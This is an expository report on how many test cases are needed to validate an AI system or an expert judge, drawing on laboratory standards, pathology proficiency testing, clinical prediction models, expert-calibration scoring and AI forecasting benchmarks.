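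Expert labels can be unreliable too. *Beyond Social Pressure* (Au and Noronha, 2026), a study of how models respond to philosophical pressure, found that an AI grader agreed with a human annotator on 78% of 152 items, while two people agreed on only 70% of a smaller set of 30. Kim's method treats human ratings as correct, so it cannot fix unreliable labels. If the plant's experts often disagree about whether a report called for a stop, they need to settle what counts as a right answer before they calculate how many answers to collect.

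### Why the saving shrinks when errors are rare

An R² of 0.7 is hard to reach when the system being graded is good. Dorner and colleagues proved that if the AI grader is no more accurate than the system it grades, no method of this kind can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half. In their experiments, larger reductions occurred only when leading models graded much weaker ones. If a plant has a grader that much better than its system, it might do better to deploy the grader instead.

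R² is even lower when the system is rarely wrong. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows how to calculate it from the system's error rate and the grader's accuracy. Suppose the grader catches 90% of wrong decisions and correctly clears 95% of right ones. If the system is wrong on 30% of reports, R² is 0.72. If it is wrong on only 2%, R² is 0.23, because most of the decisions the grader marks wrong are actually right. The plant would then need about 159 expert reviews instead of 200, even though the grader agrees with the experts 95% of the time. A grader that marked every decision right would agree with them 98% of the time but would not reduce the number of reviews needed.

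For a system that is wrong on 2% of reports, the best weight λ for this grader is about 0.27. With a weight of 1, the grader's many false alarms would add so much noise that the plant would need about two and a half times as many expert reviews as with no AI grader at all. With only a handful of real errors among the experts' cases, intervals that assume a bell curve are unreliable for the same reason as in other small tests. If the bar is strict, the plant should still test the system directly on known-answer cases.

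### Planning from a small pilot

The engineers have to estimate R² from a pilot before the main study, and a small pilot gives a poor estimate. If 30 cases show an R² of 0.7, the 95% interval for the true value runs from about 0.47 to 0.85, assuming the ratings follow a bell curve. The number of expert reviews needed to match 200 could therefore be anywhere from 34 to 113. If the engineers plan for 0.7 and collect 65 reviews, but the true value is 0.47, those reviews are equivalent to only about 120. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value or trying a range of plausible ones. If a system is wrong on 2% of reports, more than half of 30-case pilots would contain no errors, so they could not be used to estimate R².

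The final analysis has a similar problem if it uses the same few expert labels to estimate the error rate and to choose the weight for the AI grades. *PPI++* describes choosing the weight from the data as "essentially never worse" than using expert labels alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that this does not hold for small samples. With n expert labels and data that follow a bell curve, AI grades improve the estimate only if their correlation with the expert labels is above

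1 / √(n − 2)

For 20 labels, the correlation has to exceed 0.24, an R² of about 0.06. Most useful graders would meet that requirement, but the interval can still be too narrow. In an experiment with protein data, combining 20 expert labels with machine predictions that had a correlation of 0.81 gave intervals that contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the expert labels alone. Mani and colleagues recommend using half the labels to choose the weight and the other half to make the estimate, then swapping the halves and averaging the two results. This makes the intervals more reliable but raises the required correlation for 20 labels to 0.35.

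## How many cases do medical laboratories and regulators require?

Medical laboratories also have to decide how many known-answer cases to try before relying on a new test. Their rules and calculations give answers from 10 to nearly 10,000 cases, mainly because they cover three different tasks. The maker of a test has to establish how accurate it is. A laboratory that buys the test has to verify that it performs as claimed with the laboratory's own staff, equipment and patients. An examiner has to decide whether a particular person is fit to read specimens.

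The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), which publishes standards for medical laboratories, separates the first two tasks. Its *Verification of Performance of a Qualitative, Binary Output Examination Implementation Guide* sets out the minimum a laboratory must do to verify a test that regulators have already cleared. The guide warns developers not to use this kind of study to establish a test's performance.

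A plant that buys an AI system can rely on a small on-site check, as a laboratory does, only if someone has already measured the system's error rate on similar reports. Otherwise the plant has to do the maker's job of measuring that rate, which requires a larger check.

### Fifty positive and fifty negative specimens

EP12 is CLSI's standard for tests with a yes-or-no result. In the first edition, CLSI, then called NCCLS, set a minimum of 50 positive and 50 negative specimens, classified by an established method (NCCLS, 2002). Like the plant's necessary stops, the positive specimens need their own count. If 5% of a laboratory's patients have the disease, it will have to test about 1,000 routine specimens to find 50 positive ones. NCCLS advised laboratories to ask a statistician how many specimens they needed for the precision they wanted.

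The second edition of CLSI's *User Protocol for Evaluation of Qualitative Test Performance* (2008) added confidence limits for different numbers of specimens. *Estimating Clinical Agreement for a Qualitative Test* (Westgard, Garrett and Schilling, 2020) gives the lower confidence limits for a test that agrees with the established method every time.

| Specimens of one kind, all correct | Lower limit on true agreement | Error rate still possible |
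|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57% | 43% |
| 10 | 72% | 28% |
| 30 | 89% | 11% |
| 40 | 91% | 9% |
| 50 | 93% | 7% |

These are two-sided Wilson limits. The one-sided exact method gives a limit of 5.8% for 50 correct answers, so even by that method, a perfect score on the 2002 minimum does not show that a test misses fewer than 5% of positive specimens.

The third and current edition, *Evaluation of Qualitative, Binary Output Examination Performance* (Budd and De Vore, 2023), adds procedures for developers, including laboratories that create their own tests. FDA has recognised this edition as a standard for meeting regulatory requirements.

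EP12 also includes a consistency check, described in *Validation of Performance of Qualitative Tests* (Westgard and Westgard, 2021). The laboratory prepares one sample at the concentration where the test is positive half the time, one 20% stronger and one 20% weaker. It analyses each sample 20 to 40 times over five days. If the stronger sample tests positive and the weaker one negative at least 95% of the time, the laboratory can expect consistent results on samples further from the borderline.

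The plant could do something similar by submitting a few borderline reports 20 times each. The repeats would show how much the system's answers vary, but they would not count as extra cases. CLSI also tells laboratories to recheck a test when a new batch of its chemicals arrives. For an AI system, the nearest equivalent is a new version of the model.

### What FDA asks for

FDA's 2007 guidance on reporting results from diagnostic tests does not set a required number of patients. Where the reference standard is too costly to use on everyone, FDA accepts its use on a suitably chosen subset that is large enough to estimate sensitivity and specificity with "reasonable precision". The guidance advises developers to discuss the study design with FDA before collecting any data.

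The resulting studies can be large. Philips used 1,992 cases in its trial when it sought approval for a system that lets pathologists diagnose from scanned slides on a screen instead of glass slides under a microscope (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2022, *Validating Whole Slide Imaging Systems for Diagnostic Purposes in Pathology*).

Early in the Covid pandemic, the FDA recommended checking emergency tests on 30 positive and 30 negative specimens, Westgard and colleagues report. Laboratories could make the positive specimens by adding control material to samples, and 20 of the 30 were to be weak, at one to two times the lowest concentration the test could detect. An already authorised test then had to confirm the first five positive and first five negative results from real patients. A test that gets all 30 specimens right could still have an error rate of about 11%, but in an epidemic a long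 delay could have done more harm than that uncertainty.

FDA recommended trying COVID-19 antibody tests on 75 specimens taken before December 2019, an easy source of known answers because they should contain no antibodies to the virus. If a test gave correct negative results for at least 98% of them, which allows one false positive, the laboratory did not have to check whether the test also reacted to antibodies against a list of other viruses. A test with a 5% false positive rate would still have about an 11% chance of passing.

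### The 60-case rule for digital slides

The College of American Pathologists (CAP), a professional body, recommends that a laboratory installing a slide-scanning system test it on at least 60 cases for one use, such as frozen sections, and another 20 to cover extras such as special stains. The laboratory does not have to repeat a trial of 1,992 cases. The same pathologist reads each case on glass and on screen, at least two weeks apart, and the score is the share of cases on which the two diagnoses agree.

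This score does not measure whether either diagnosis is right. The rule also applies only to people reading images. Evans and colleagues left automated image analysis out of the current guideline, so the 60-case rule is no basis for approving an AI system that reads the slides itself.

CAP first recommended 60 cases in 2013. For the 2022 update, Evans and colleagues reviewed 33 studies, each with 40 to 8,069 cases, and grouped them by number of cases.

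| Average number of cases | Average agreement between glass and screen |
|---|---|
| 41 | 85% |
| 64 | 93% |
| 231 | 93% |
| 767 | 93% |

The panel concluded that agreement neither improves nor worsens beyond 60 cases, and it kept that number. Some commenters on the draft thought 60 was too few to cover the complexity of real work, while others thought it was too many to be practical.

The plateau in the table does not show that 60 cases are enough. Pathologists should agree with their own earlier readings about equally often, on average, in studies of any size, except perhaps for the effect of practice. A larger study estimates that agreement more precisely, but averages across studies do not show the gain in precision. The 85% comes from only two studies, and the panel acknowledged that it would need more small studies to refine the minimum.

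If the two readings at a single laboratory agree on 57 of 60 cases, or 95%, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 99%, so switching to the screen might change anywhere from one diagnosis in 100 to one in seven.

CAP also asks laboratories to investigate if agreement falls below 95%, roughly the average in published studies. Some commenters objected that 5% disagreement is too much, especially if it affects treatment. The panel replied that pathologists disagree with themselves when they read the same glass slide twice, and that 95% is not a pass mark. A laboratory that falls short should look for a cause, such as poor slide preparation, a scanner fault or one pathologist who accounts for most of the disagreements. If it cannot fix the problem, it can keep reading the affected specimen types on glass.

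The panel was right not to make 95% agreement a pass mark. With 60 cases, a laboratory whose true agreement rate is 95% would fail 35% of the time, and one whose true rate is 90% would pass 14% of the time.

Sixty cases are better suited to finding local faults. If a scanner setting spoils 5% of a laboratory's cases, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The arithmetic is the same as for the plant's 59 reports, although CAP arrived at its number by a different method. A check of this size makes sense after a large trial has measured the system's accuracy, but it cannot replace that trial.

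### The ten-slide Pap examination

Tests of individual people require the fewest cases. In a Pap test, a laboratory checks cervical cells on a slide for cancer or changes that can lead to it. A 1988 US law requires the people who read these slides to take regular proficiency tests, and a national testing programme began in 2005. The first test has ten slides and lasts two hours. The reader classifies each slide as unsatisfactory, negative, low-grade abnormality or high-grade abnormality, which includes cancer.

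A right answer earns 10 points, and the pass mark is 90. The scoring is stricter for pathologists, who make the final diagnosis, than for cytotechnologists, who usually screen the slides first.

| Right answer | Reader's answer | Pathologist's points | Cytotechnologist's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-grade | Low-grade | 5 | 10 |
| High-grade | Negative | −5 | −5 |
| Negative | Low-grade or high-grade | 0 | 5 |
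| Negative | Unsatisfactory | 5 | 5 |

A reader who calls a high-grade slide negative can score at most 85 and so fails. Anyone who fails may take a second ten-slide test. According to Crothers, Blond and Chmara (2014), readers who fail twice must retrain, have their earlier slides checked, and stop reading Pap tests until they pass. The third test has 20 slides and lasts four hours.

The pass rates below come from *Final 2005 National Cytology Proficiency Testing Results* and from the *Cytology GYN Proficiency Testing Statistics* of the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees the programme.

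| Readers | First test, 2005 | Second test, 2005 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cytotechnologists | 93% | 96% | 97% |
| Pathologists working with a cytotechnologist | 90% | 92% | 97% |
| Pathologists working without one | 67% | 66% | 84% |
| All readers | 91% | 90% | 97% |

Ten slides are too few to judge one person reliably. In a simplified version of the test, every slide counts equally and a reader needs nine right out of ten. A reader who gets 80% of slides right in the long run has a 38% chance of passing, or 61% with a second attempt. A reader who gets 95% right has a 9% chance of failing. To limit the chance of passing the weaker reader and the chance of failing the stronger one to 5% each on a single attempt, the test would need 50 slides, with five errors allowed. It would take ten hours at the present pace.

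The 2005 results suggest that chance played a large part in who failed. Those who failed the first test did about as well on the second as their whole group had done on the first. If the first test had picked out the weaker readers in each group, they should have done worse. The comparison is not conclusive, because some may have studied between the tests and about 4% of those who failed did not take the second.

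The test is more informative about groups than about individuals, because several hundred people who each read ten slides produce thousands of answers. Pathologists working without a cytotechnologist had the lowest pass rate in both years. Working conditions may explain part of the gap, since other pathologists receive slides that a cytotechnologist has already screened.

### Objections to the slides and the scoring

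Birdsong, Howell and colleagues (2006), in *Scientific issues related to the cytology proficiency testing regulations*, set out the profession's objections on behalf of a consortium of cytology organisations. They wanted the government to suspend the programme while reconsidering its design. They also argued for testing every five years instead of every year, and for testing laboratories instead of individuals, because readers can normally consult colleagues about a doubtful slide.

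Their main scientific objection was that agreement among three pathologists was not enough to qualify a slide for the test. In one workshop, 92% and 94% of readers gave the expected answer to two low-grade slides, but only 67% did so for a third. In the simplified test, a reader who is right 95% of the time on nine slides but only 67% of the time on the tenth fails 17% of the time, almost twice as often as a reader who is right 95% of the time on all ten.

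Birdsong and colleagues called for *field validation*, which means trying each slide on many working readers before using it to judge anyone. In the programme they gave as an example, a slide needed at least 20 responses, and at least 90% of them had to fall in the correct broad category. The standard error of that percentage also had to be 5 percentage points or less, so a slide with only 20 responses needed at least 19 correct.

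Many slides failed, even though three experienced pathologists and the supplying laboratory had agreed on the answer for each one, and tissue samples had confirmed the abnormal results.

| Expected answer | Conventional slides that failed | ThinPrep slides that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Low-grade | 31.8% | 15.8% |
| High-grade | 9% | 17.6% |
| Unsatisfactory | over 50% | over 50% |

ThinPrep is a method that suspends the cells in liquid before placing them on the slide. A slide can fail field validation because its answer key is wrong or because it is hard to read, and removing the hard ones makes the examination easier than everyday work. Slides also fade and get scratched, so Birdsong and colleagues wanted the organisers to keep monitoring them and not to penalise anyone for misreading a slide that fell below the standard during a round of testing.

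The second objection was that the point system was out of date. It came from a time when doctors often followed low-grade results with a repeat Pap test and sent only high-grade ones for closer examination. By 2006, guidelines recommended a closer examination for both, so confusing the two no longer changed the patient's next step. Birdsong and colleagues reasonably proposed reducing the penalty for that mistake from 5 points to 2.5.

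Their proposal for missed high-grade slides is harder to defend. They saw no justification for punishing a missed high-grade slide more than a false alarm and wanted to replace the −5 with zero. With the pass mark still at 90, a reader could then call a cancer negative and pass. Unequal points make sense because a missed cancer usually does more harm than an unnecessary examination. But a ten-slide test has room for very few high-grade slides. If it contains only one, a reader who misses 20% of such slides will get it right four times out of five.

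Later results partly answer the objection about slides. CAP began offering its own version of the test in 2006, with field-validated slides. *Gynecologic cytology proficiency testing failures* (2011) covers 37,029 first attempts over four years. The failure rate was 3.4% for cytotechnologists, 4.2% for pathologists reading slides that a cytotechnologist had already screened, and 13.7% for pathologists screening their own. Each rate was at most half the 2005 rate. Better slides may explain part of the fall, but rates kept falling during the four years, so experience with the test and the departure of weaker readers may also have contributed.

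The same data show that the scoring affects who passes. Among cytotechnologists, 76% of failures were automatic. Among pathologists screening their own slides, false alarms were the more common problem, and more of these pathologists would have passed under the cytotechnologists' scoring.

Crothers and colleagues, who work on CAP's test, report that more than 99% of readers pass within three attempts and that there is no solid evidence that the programme has improved patient care. They suggest that the test has discouraged some pathologists who screen their own slides, the weakest group, from continuing. The number of such pathologists taking the test fell by 61%, from 468 in 2005 to 183 in 2025, while the total number of readers tested fell by a third.

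Ten slides may be acceptable as an annual check on people who have already completed accredited training and passed longer examinations. An AI system has no such record unless someone has tested it at length, so a ten-case examination is not sufficient for it just because people take one.

### When the answer is a probability

Some medical tools estimate a patient's risk instead of giving a yes or no. Researchers who validate such a tool on new patients have to check whether its probabilities are accurate, which can take far more cases than checking yes-or-no answers. An AI system at the plant could likewise report a probability, such as a 30% chance that the plant must stop.

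A common rule is to test a clinical prediction model on at least 100 patients who had the predicted event, such as death, and 100 who did not. For a graph of predicted against observed risk, the usual advice is 200 of each. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* that these rules can give a study that is too small or needlessly large, because the precision of the results also depends on the model and on how widely its predictions vary.

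They illustrate this with a model that predicts which Covid patients will deteriorate in hospital. About 43% of the patients did. In simulations where the model's probabilities were exactly right, studies with 100 events (patients who deteriorated) gave graphs that differed by 20 to 25 percentage points across most of the range. With 200 events, the graphs differed by 15 to 20 points. A doctor could not tell from one such study whether the model was accurate.

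Their method replaces the fixed rule with four calculations, each based on how precisely the researchers want to know one measure.

- The *observed/expected ratio* compares the number of events with the number the model predicted. The ideal value is 1.
- The *calibration slope* shows whether predictions are too extreme. It is 1 for an accurate model, and below 1 if high predictions tend to be too high and low ones too low.
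- The *c statistic* is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a patient who has the event than to one who does not.
- *Net benefit* measures the value of decisions based on the model, counting both the events caught and the false alarms at a chosen risk threshold.

The study needs the largest of the four numbers. Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, work through an example in which a model predicts the failure of a mechanical heart valve. The failure rate is 1.8%. For the observed/expected ratio, the number of patients is

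N = (1 − φ) / (φ × SE²)

where φ is the share of patients who have the event and SE is the acceptable standard error of the ratio's logarithm. With φ at 0.018 and SE at 0.245, N is 909. The other measures require more.

| Measure | Width of the 95% interval | Patients | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed/expected ratio | 1.0 | 909 | 16 |
| c statistic | 0.1 | 5,125 | 92 |
| Net benefit, as a share of its maximum | 0.2 | 6,443 | 116 |
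| Calibration slope | 0.2 | 9,835 | 177 |

The study therefore needs 9,835 patients, of whom about 177 would have a valve failure. A rule of 100 valve failures would require about 5,600 patients, and a rule of 200 would require about 11,100.

No other fixed number of events would work for every model either. The next table shows what three models from the two papers need for the same precision in the calibration slope, an interval 0.2 wide.

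| Predicted event | Share of patients who have it | Patients | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-valve failure | 1.8% | 9,835 | 177 |
| Blood clot in a deep vein | 22% | 2,407 | 529 |
| Deterioration with Covid | 43% | 2,137 | 918 |

The valve model needs the most patients because failures are rare. But it needs the fewest events, partly because its predictions are the most spread out. The slope of a line is easier to measure when the points are far apart.

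The number of patients required depends heavily on the precision the researchers choose. For the Covid model, Riley and colleagues settled on an interval 0.3 wide, which lowers the requirement from 2,137 patients to 949, with 408 events. They judged that the extra patients would improve the graph too little to justify the cost. At that width, estimating the valve model's slope would take only about 4,400 patients, so the 6,443 needed for net benefit would determine the size of the study.

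The required sample size also depends on the assumed spread of predictions. For the valve model, Riley and colleagues calculated a requirement of 4,555 patients using a rough bell curve drawn by eye from a published graph, but 17,049 when they inferred the spread from the c statistic alone. They recommend a pilot study if nothing better is available.

If 5% of the plant's reports call for a stop, the rule of 100 events would require about 2,000 settled reports, but that might be too few or too many. To calculate how many they need, the engineers could first run the system on a large batch of ordinary reports and see how widely its probabilities are spread. They do not need the right answers for this step, so investigators would not have to settle any reports until the calculation was done.

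## How many questions tell a well-calibrated judge from an overconfident one?

Medical researchers need hundreds or thousands of patients to check whether a model's probabilities are accurate. Researchers who study expert judgment usually try to check an expert with about ten questions. They can use so few partly because the expert gives a range for each unknown quantity, rather than the chance of an event, and every range has the same stated probability.

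An engineer or an AI system at the plant might be 90% sure that a leaking seal will last between 5 and 60 days. Such ranges contain the true value 90% of the time if the judge is well calibrated, and less often if the judge is overconfident, because the ranges are then too narrow.

### Cooke's calibration score

The best-known way to score such ranges is the *classical model*, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) explains that the model's seed questions come from the experts' own field, not from general knowledge such as the population of Venice. The experts must not know the answers.

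For each question, the expert gives a 5% point, a 50% point (the median) and a 95% point. An expert who answers 5, 20 and 60 days for the seal sees a 5% chance that it fails within 5 days, a 50% chance within 20 and a 95% chance within 60. The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, the bins will contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values in the long run.

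After N questions, the analyst compares the observed share in each bin, s, with the expected share, p:

2N·I(s|p) = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

An empty bin adds nothing to the sum. The result is zero if the shares match exactly, and it grows as they differ more. For a well-calibrated expert and a large N, the result follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The *calibration score* is a p-value, the probability under that distribution of a mismatch at least as large as the one observed. A higher score is better.

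Suppose that on 10 questions, the numbers of true values in the four bins are 2, 3, 3 and 2. The statistic is

20 × [2 × 0.2 ln(0.2/0.05) + 2 × 0.3 ln(0.3/0.45)] = 6.2

which gives a score of 0.10. The expert's 90% ranges contained the truth only six times out of 10, but the score is still above 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting the claim that an expert is well calibrated.

| True values in the four bins | Ranges containing the truth | Calibration score |
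|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 8 of 10 | 0.83 |
| 1, 6, 2, 1 | 8 of 10 | 0.39 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6 of 10 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 4 of 10 | 0.002 |

The first row is the best possible result with 10 questions, because 5% of 10 is half a question. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) uses the first two rows to show how fragile the score is. Its two imaginary experts give the same answers, except that the second expert's medians are exactly right on four questions. A true value equal to the median counts in the lower bin, so these better guesses reduce the score from 0.83 to 0.39. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into differences between scores above 0.05.

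Experts can also be well calibrated while giving vague answers. An expert who answered 5, 50 and 95 to every question about a percentage would be well calibrated if the true values were spread evenly from 0 to 100. Cooke's *information score* therefore measures how concentrated the answers are compared with an even spread over the plausible range. If wᵢ is the share of that range that bin i covers, the score for one question is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/wᵢ). The answer 5, 50 and 95 scores zero, while 5, 15 and 25 scores 1.2.

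Analysts set each expert's weight by averaging the information score over the questions and multiplying it by the calibration score. According to Colson and Cooke, information scores typically differ by a factor of about three within a study, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude, so an expert cannot make up for poor calibration by giving very narrow ranges.

### How often a short test misleads

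*Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) simulated three kinds of expert to find out what a few seed questions can show.

| Expert | How often 90% ranges contain the truth | Average score on 5 questions | Average score on 10 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly calibrated | 90% | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Mildly overconfident | 80% | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Severely overconfident | 60% | 0.23 | 0.13 |

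The severely overconfident expert, whose ranges miss the truth four times as often as they should, scores below 0.05 on 36% of five-question tests and 54% of ten-question tests. Almost half of the ten-question tests would therefore fail to reject this expert. The score is more useful for ranking two experts, but the severely overconfident one still outscores the perfectly calibrated one 24% of the time on five questions and 14% on ten.

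Cooke found that, as a rule of thumb, 20 questions can distinguish a severely overconfident expert from a well-calibrated one. Ten can be enough if the expert's estimates also lean heavily in one direction. Even 50 cannot distinguish a mildly overconfident expert from a perfectly calibrated one.

Part of the difficulty is that the score depends on whether the medians are too high or too low as well as whether the ranges are too narrow, which makes it less sensitive to overconfidence alone. A tester who cares only about overconfidence can count how many true values fall outside the ranges. According to Colson and Cooke, a well-calibrated expert has a 7% chance of at least three such misses in 10 questions, a 1% chance of at least four and a 0.2% chance of at least five.

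If the tester rejects anyone who misses four or more of 10 questions, the binomial formula gives a 62% chance of catching the severely overconfident expert. If the tester asks 20 questions and rejects anyone who misses five or more, the chance rises to 95%, and a perfectly calibrated expert fails only 4% of the time. The tester needs about 80 questions to have an 80% chance of catching the mildly overconfident expert.

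Few studies use that many questions. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) lists 49 studies, of which 23 used exactly 10 seed questions and only three used 20 or more. Even so, 383 of the 516 experts, or 74%, scored below 0.05. Cooke's severely overconfident expert would score that low on only 54% of ten-question tests. Some of the real experts answered more than 10 questions, which makes poor calibration easier to detect, but many were probably even worse calibrated than Cooke's example. Within a study, the best expert's score was generally at least 10,000 times the worst expert's. Ten questions can reveal differences that large, but they cannot confirm that an expert is good.

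The original advice was to use eight to ten seed questions. Hanea and Nane now recommend at least 15, in a workshop of a day or more with no more than 35 real questions. Fatigue limits how many questions people can answer, but an AI system can answer hundreds. The plant would instead be limited by how many questions it can find true values for.

### Why a good score does not prove good calibration

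Cooke's score presumes that the expert is well calibrated, so a shortage of evidence favours the expert. Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson (2022) object in *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?* that failing to reject this presumption is not evidence that it is true. They also argue that accepting a badly calibrated expert is a more serious mistake than failing to recognise a well-calibrated one.

In simulations from Dharmarathne's doctoral thesis, *Exploring the Statistical Aspects of Expert Elicited Experiments* (2020), an overconfident expert's 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time. Cooke's test detects this overconfidence 61% of the time with 25 questions and about 90% of the time with 50. When the test misses it with 25 questions, the expert's average score is 0.26, which is high enough for the expert to be given considerable weight.

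Colson and Cooke stress that the classical model uses the p-value to score experts, not to accept or reject them. This avoids the objection to a fixed threshold, but a short test can also rank experts in the wrong order. An organisation deciding whether to trust a single AI system must still accept or reject it.

A common alternative is to compare the share of ranges that contain the truth with the stated 90%. If only an exact match counts as good calibration, a perfectly calibrated expert passes 39% of the time with 10 questions and only 13% of the time with 100, so asking more questions makes a good expert more likely to fail.

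*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* used this standard with four questions. Of 93 experts, 20 had exactly three of the four outcomes inside their 75% ranges. A perfectly calibrated person would do that only 42% of the time, so the result is weak evidence about any one expert's calibration. The average across experts is more informative. Their ranges contained 1.82 of the four outcomes, or about 46% instead of 75%. But all four questions were about the same pandemic, so one surprise could have caused many of the misses.

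Dharmarathne and colleagues propose an *equivalence test*, in which the expert is presumed to be badly calibrated until the results show otherwise. An expert who gives 90% ranges passes only if the results show, at a 5% risk of error, that the ranges contain the truth between 85% and 95% of the time. The pass limits below come from the thesis, and the last column is calculated from the binomial formula.

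| Questions | Ranges that must contain the truth | Chance that a perfectly calibrated expert passes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91 | 13% |
| 150 | 135 to 137 | 31% |
| 200 | 179 to 184 | 50% |
| 250 | 223 to 231 | 63% |

Scores at the edge of these limits can pass only by a random draw. For the shorter tests in the thesis, with 10 to 80 questions, a draw is the only way to pass. In a Japanese study on nuclear waste disposal, the best of 21 experts gave 90% ranges that contained the truth on 14 of 16 questions. That score required a draw, which the expert lost. Dharmarathne and colleagues call the number of questions needed "prohibitive".

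The thesis also proposes an equivalence test for Cooke's four bins. To pass, an expert must show that their long-run shares across the bins are closer to the expected ones than if every bin were off by five percentage points. An expert cannot pass with 10 questions, because even the best possible split, 1, 4, 4, 1, is off by five points in every bin. In simulations with 25 to 80 questions, badly calibrated experts almost never passed. The thesis leaves open how often well-calibrated experts would pass.

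The plant could make the test easier by dropping the upper limit, since ranges that are slightly too wide are usually less dangerous than ranges that are too narrow. Suppose it wants to rule out a system whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 80% of the time. With 90 questions and at most 11 misses allowed, such a system would pass about 4% of the time and a perfectly calibrated one about 81%.

### When the system gives the chance of an event

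The plant's system would more often state the probability that a report calls for a stop. Hanea and Nane note that checking probabilities of events takes many more seed questions than checking ranges. All 90% ranges can go into one count, but a system may say 5% for one report and 70% for the next, so those answers can't all go into one count.

AI testers often measure calibration by grouping predictions with similar probabilities. For each group, they calculate the size of the gap between the average stated probability and the share of events that happened. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The result is the *expected calibration error*.

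In small sets, this measure makes every system look worse than it is. Suppose a perfectly calibrated system says 35% for 10 reports. The number that call for a stop must be a whole number, so the observed share cannot be exactly 35%, and chance will often move it further away. Because the measure ignores the direction of the gaps, a share that is too high in one group cannot cancel a share that is too low in another. If a group has m cases and a true probability q, the average gap due to chance alone is roughly

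0.8 × √(q(1 − q)/m)

The next table applies this reasoning to a perfectly calibrated system that uses the probabilities 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95% equally often.

| Questions | Questions per group | Average calibration error of a perfect system |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 15 points |
| 100 | 10 | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | 3 points |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 point |

With 100 questions, a system whose probabilities are all five points off would have an average measured calibration error of about 11 points, barely more than a perfectly calibrated system. The engineers should therefore compare the measured error with the error that chance alone would produce, rather than with zero. They can estimate that error by simulating outcomes as if the system's stated probabilities were exactly right. Using fewer groups reduces the error that chance adds, but probabilities that are too high may then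 cancel out ones that are too low in the same group.

Many forecasting contests score each probability against what happened instead of grouping the probabilities. One such measure, the *Brier score*, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better, but a good score does not guarantee good calibration.

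In an example from Cooke, two weather forecasters each make 1,000 forecasts, using the ten probabilities from 5% to 95% equally often. The first is perfectly calibrated, since it rains on exactly the stated share of days, and has a Brier score of 0.168. With the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. These forecasts are badly calibrated but get a better score, 0.083, because they separate wet days from dry ones perfectly. Cooke uses the example to argue against measuring calibration with such scores. The second forecaster would be more useful to a plant that only needs to know whether to stop, but a plant that multiplies probabilities by costs would need to correct the numbers first.

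### How many questions compare AI systems with human forecasters

Current comparisons between AI systems and the best human forecasters measure accuracy of this kind, and some use about 100 questions. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, set a team of 10 AI systems against 10 of its professional forecasters on 99 questions in spring 2026, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. On a yes-or-no question that turns out yes, the AI team's score is

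100 × ln(AI team's probability / human team's probability)

A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the humans did better.

| Season | AI team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
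| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

The difference between the humans and the AI team was not statistically significant in the fourth quarter of 2024 or in spring 2026. But the 2024 result was compatible with a human lead of almost 19 points, while the 2026 result rules out a lead of more than about five. If Metaculus had set a non-inferiority margin of five points in advance, the AI team would have passed in spring 2026.

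The interval narrowed even though the number of questions barely changed, from 93 in the second quarter of 2025 to 99. It narrowed because the two teams' forecasts had become more alike, so their scores differed less from question to question.

Metaculus warns that the latest result "should not be confused with a tie". If the true gap is 1.25 points and scores vary as much as they did in spring, it would take about 1,300 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The result also depends on the measure used. The humans did better on 64% of the questions, which would be a significant lead if only the number of wins counted (a p-value of about 0.01). But many of the AI team's wins were by larger margins, which brought the averages close together.

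ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) described several systems as "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters. The p-value for a difference was 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. These p-values do not show parity, for the same reason that a high calibration score does not show good calibration. The intervals show how large a difference remains possible. The institute reports that many of them overlap substantially with the superforecasters' and considers the results more consistent with parity than with AI systems being better.

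ForecastBench also has a preliminary ranking, which a system can enter once 225 of its forecasts on automatically generated questions have resolved. The institute's own analysis suggests that these early rankings are robust. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) points out that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March 2026, but only one still did in April, after more questions had resolved. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but such changes are normal when systems are close together and there are few questions. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in the preliminary ranking.

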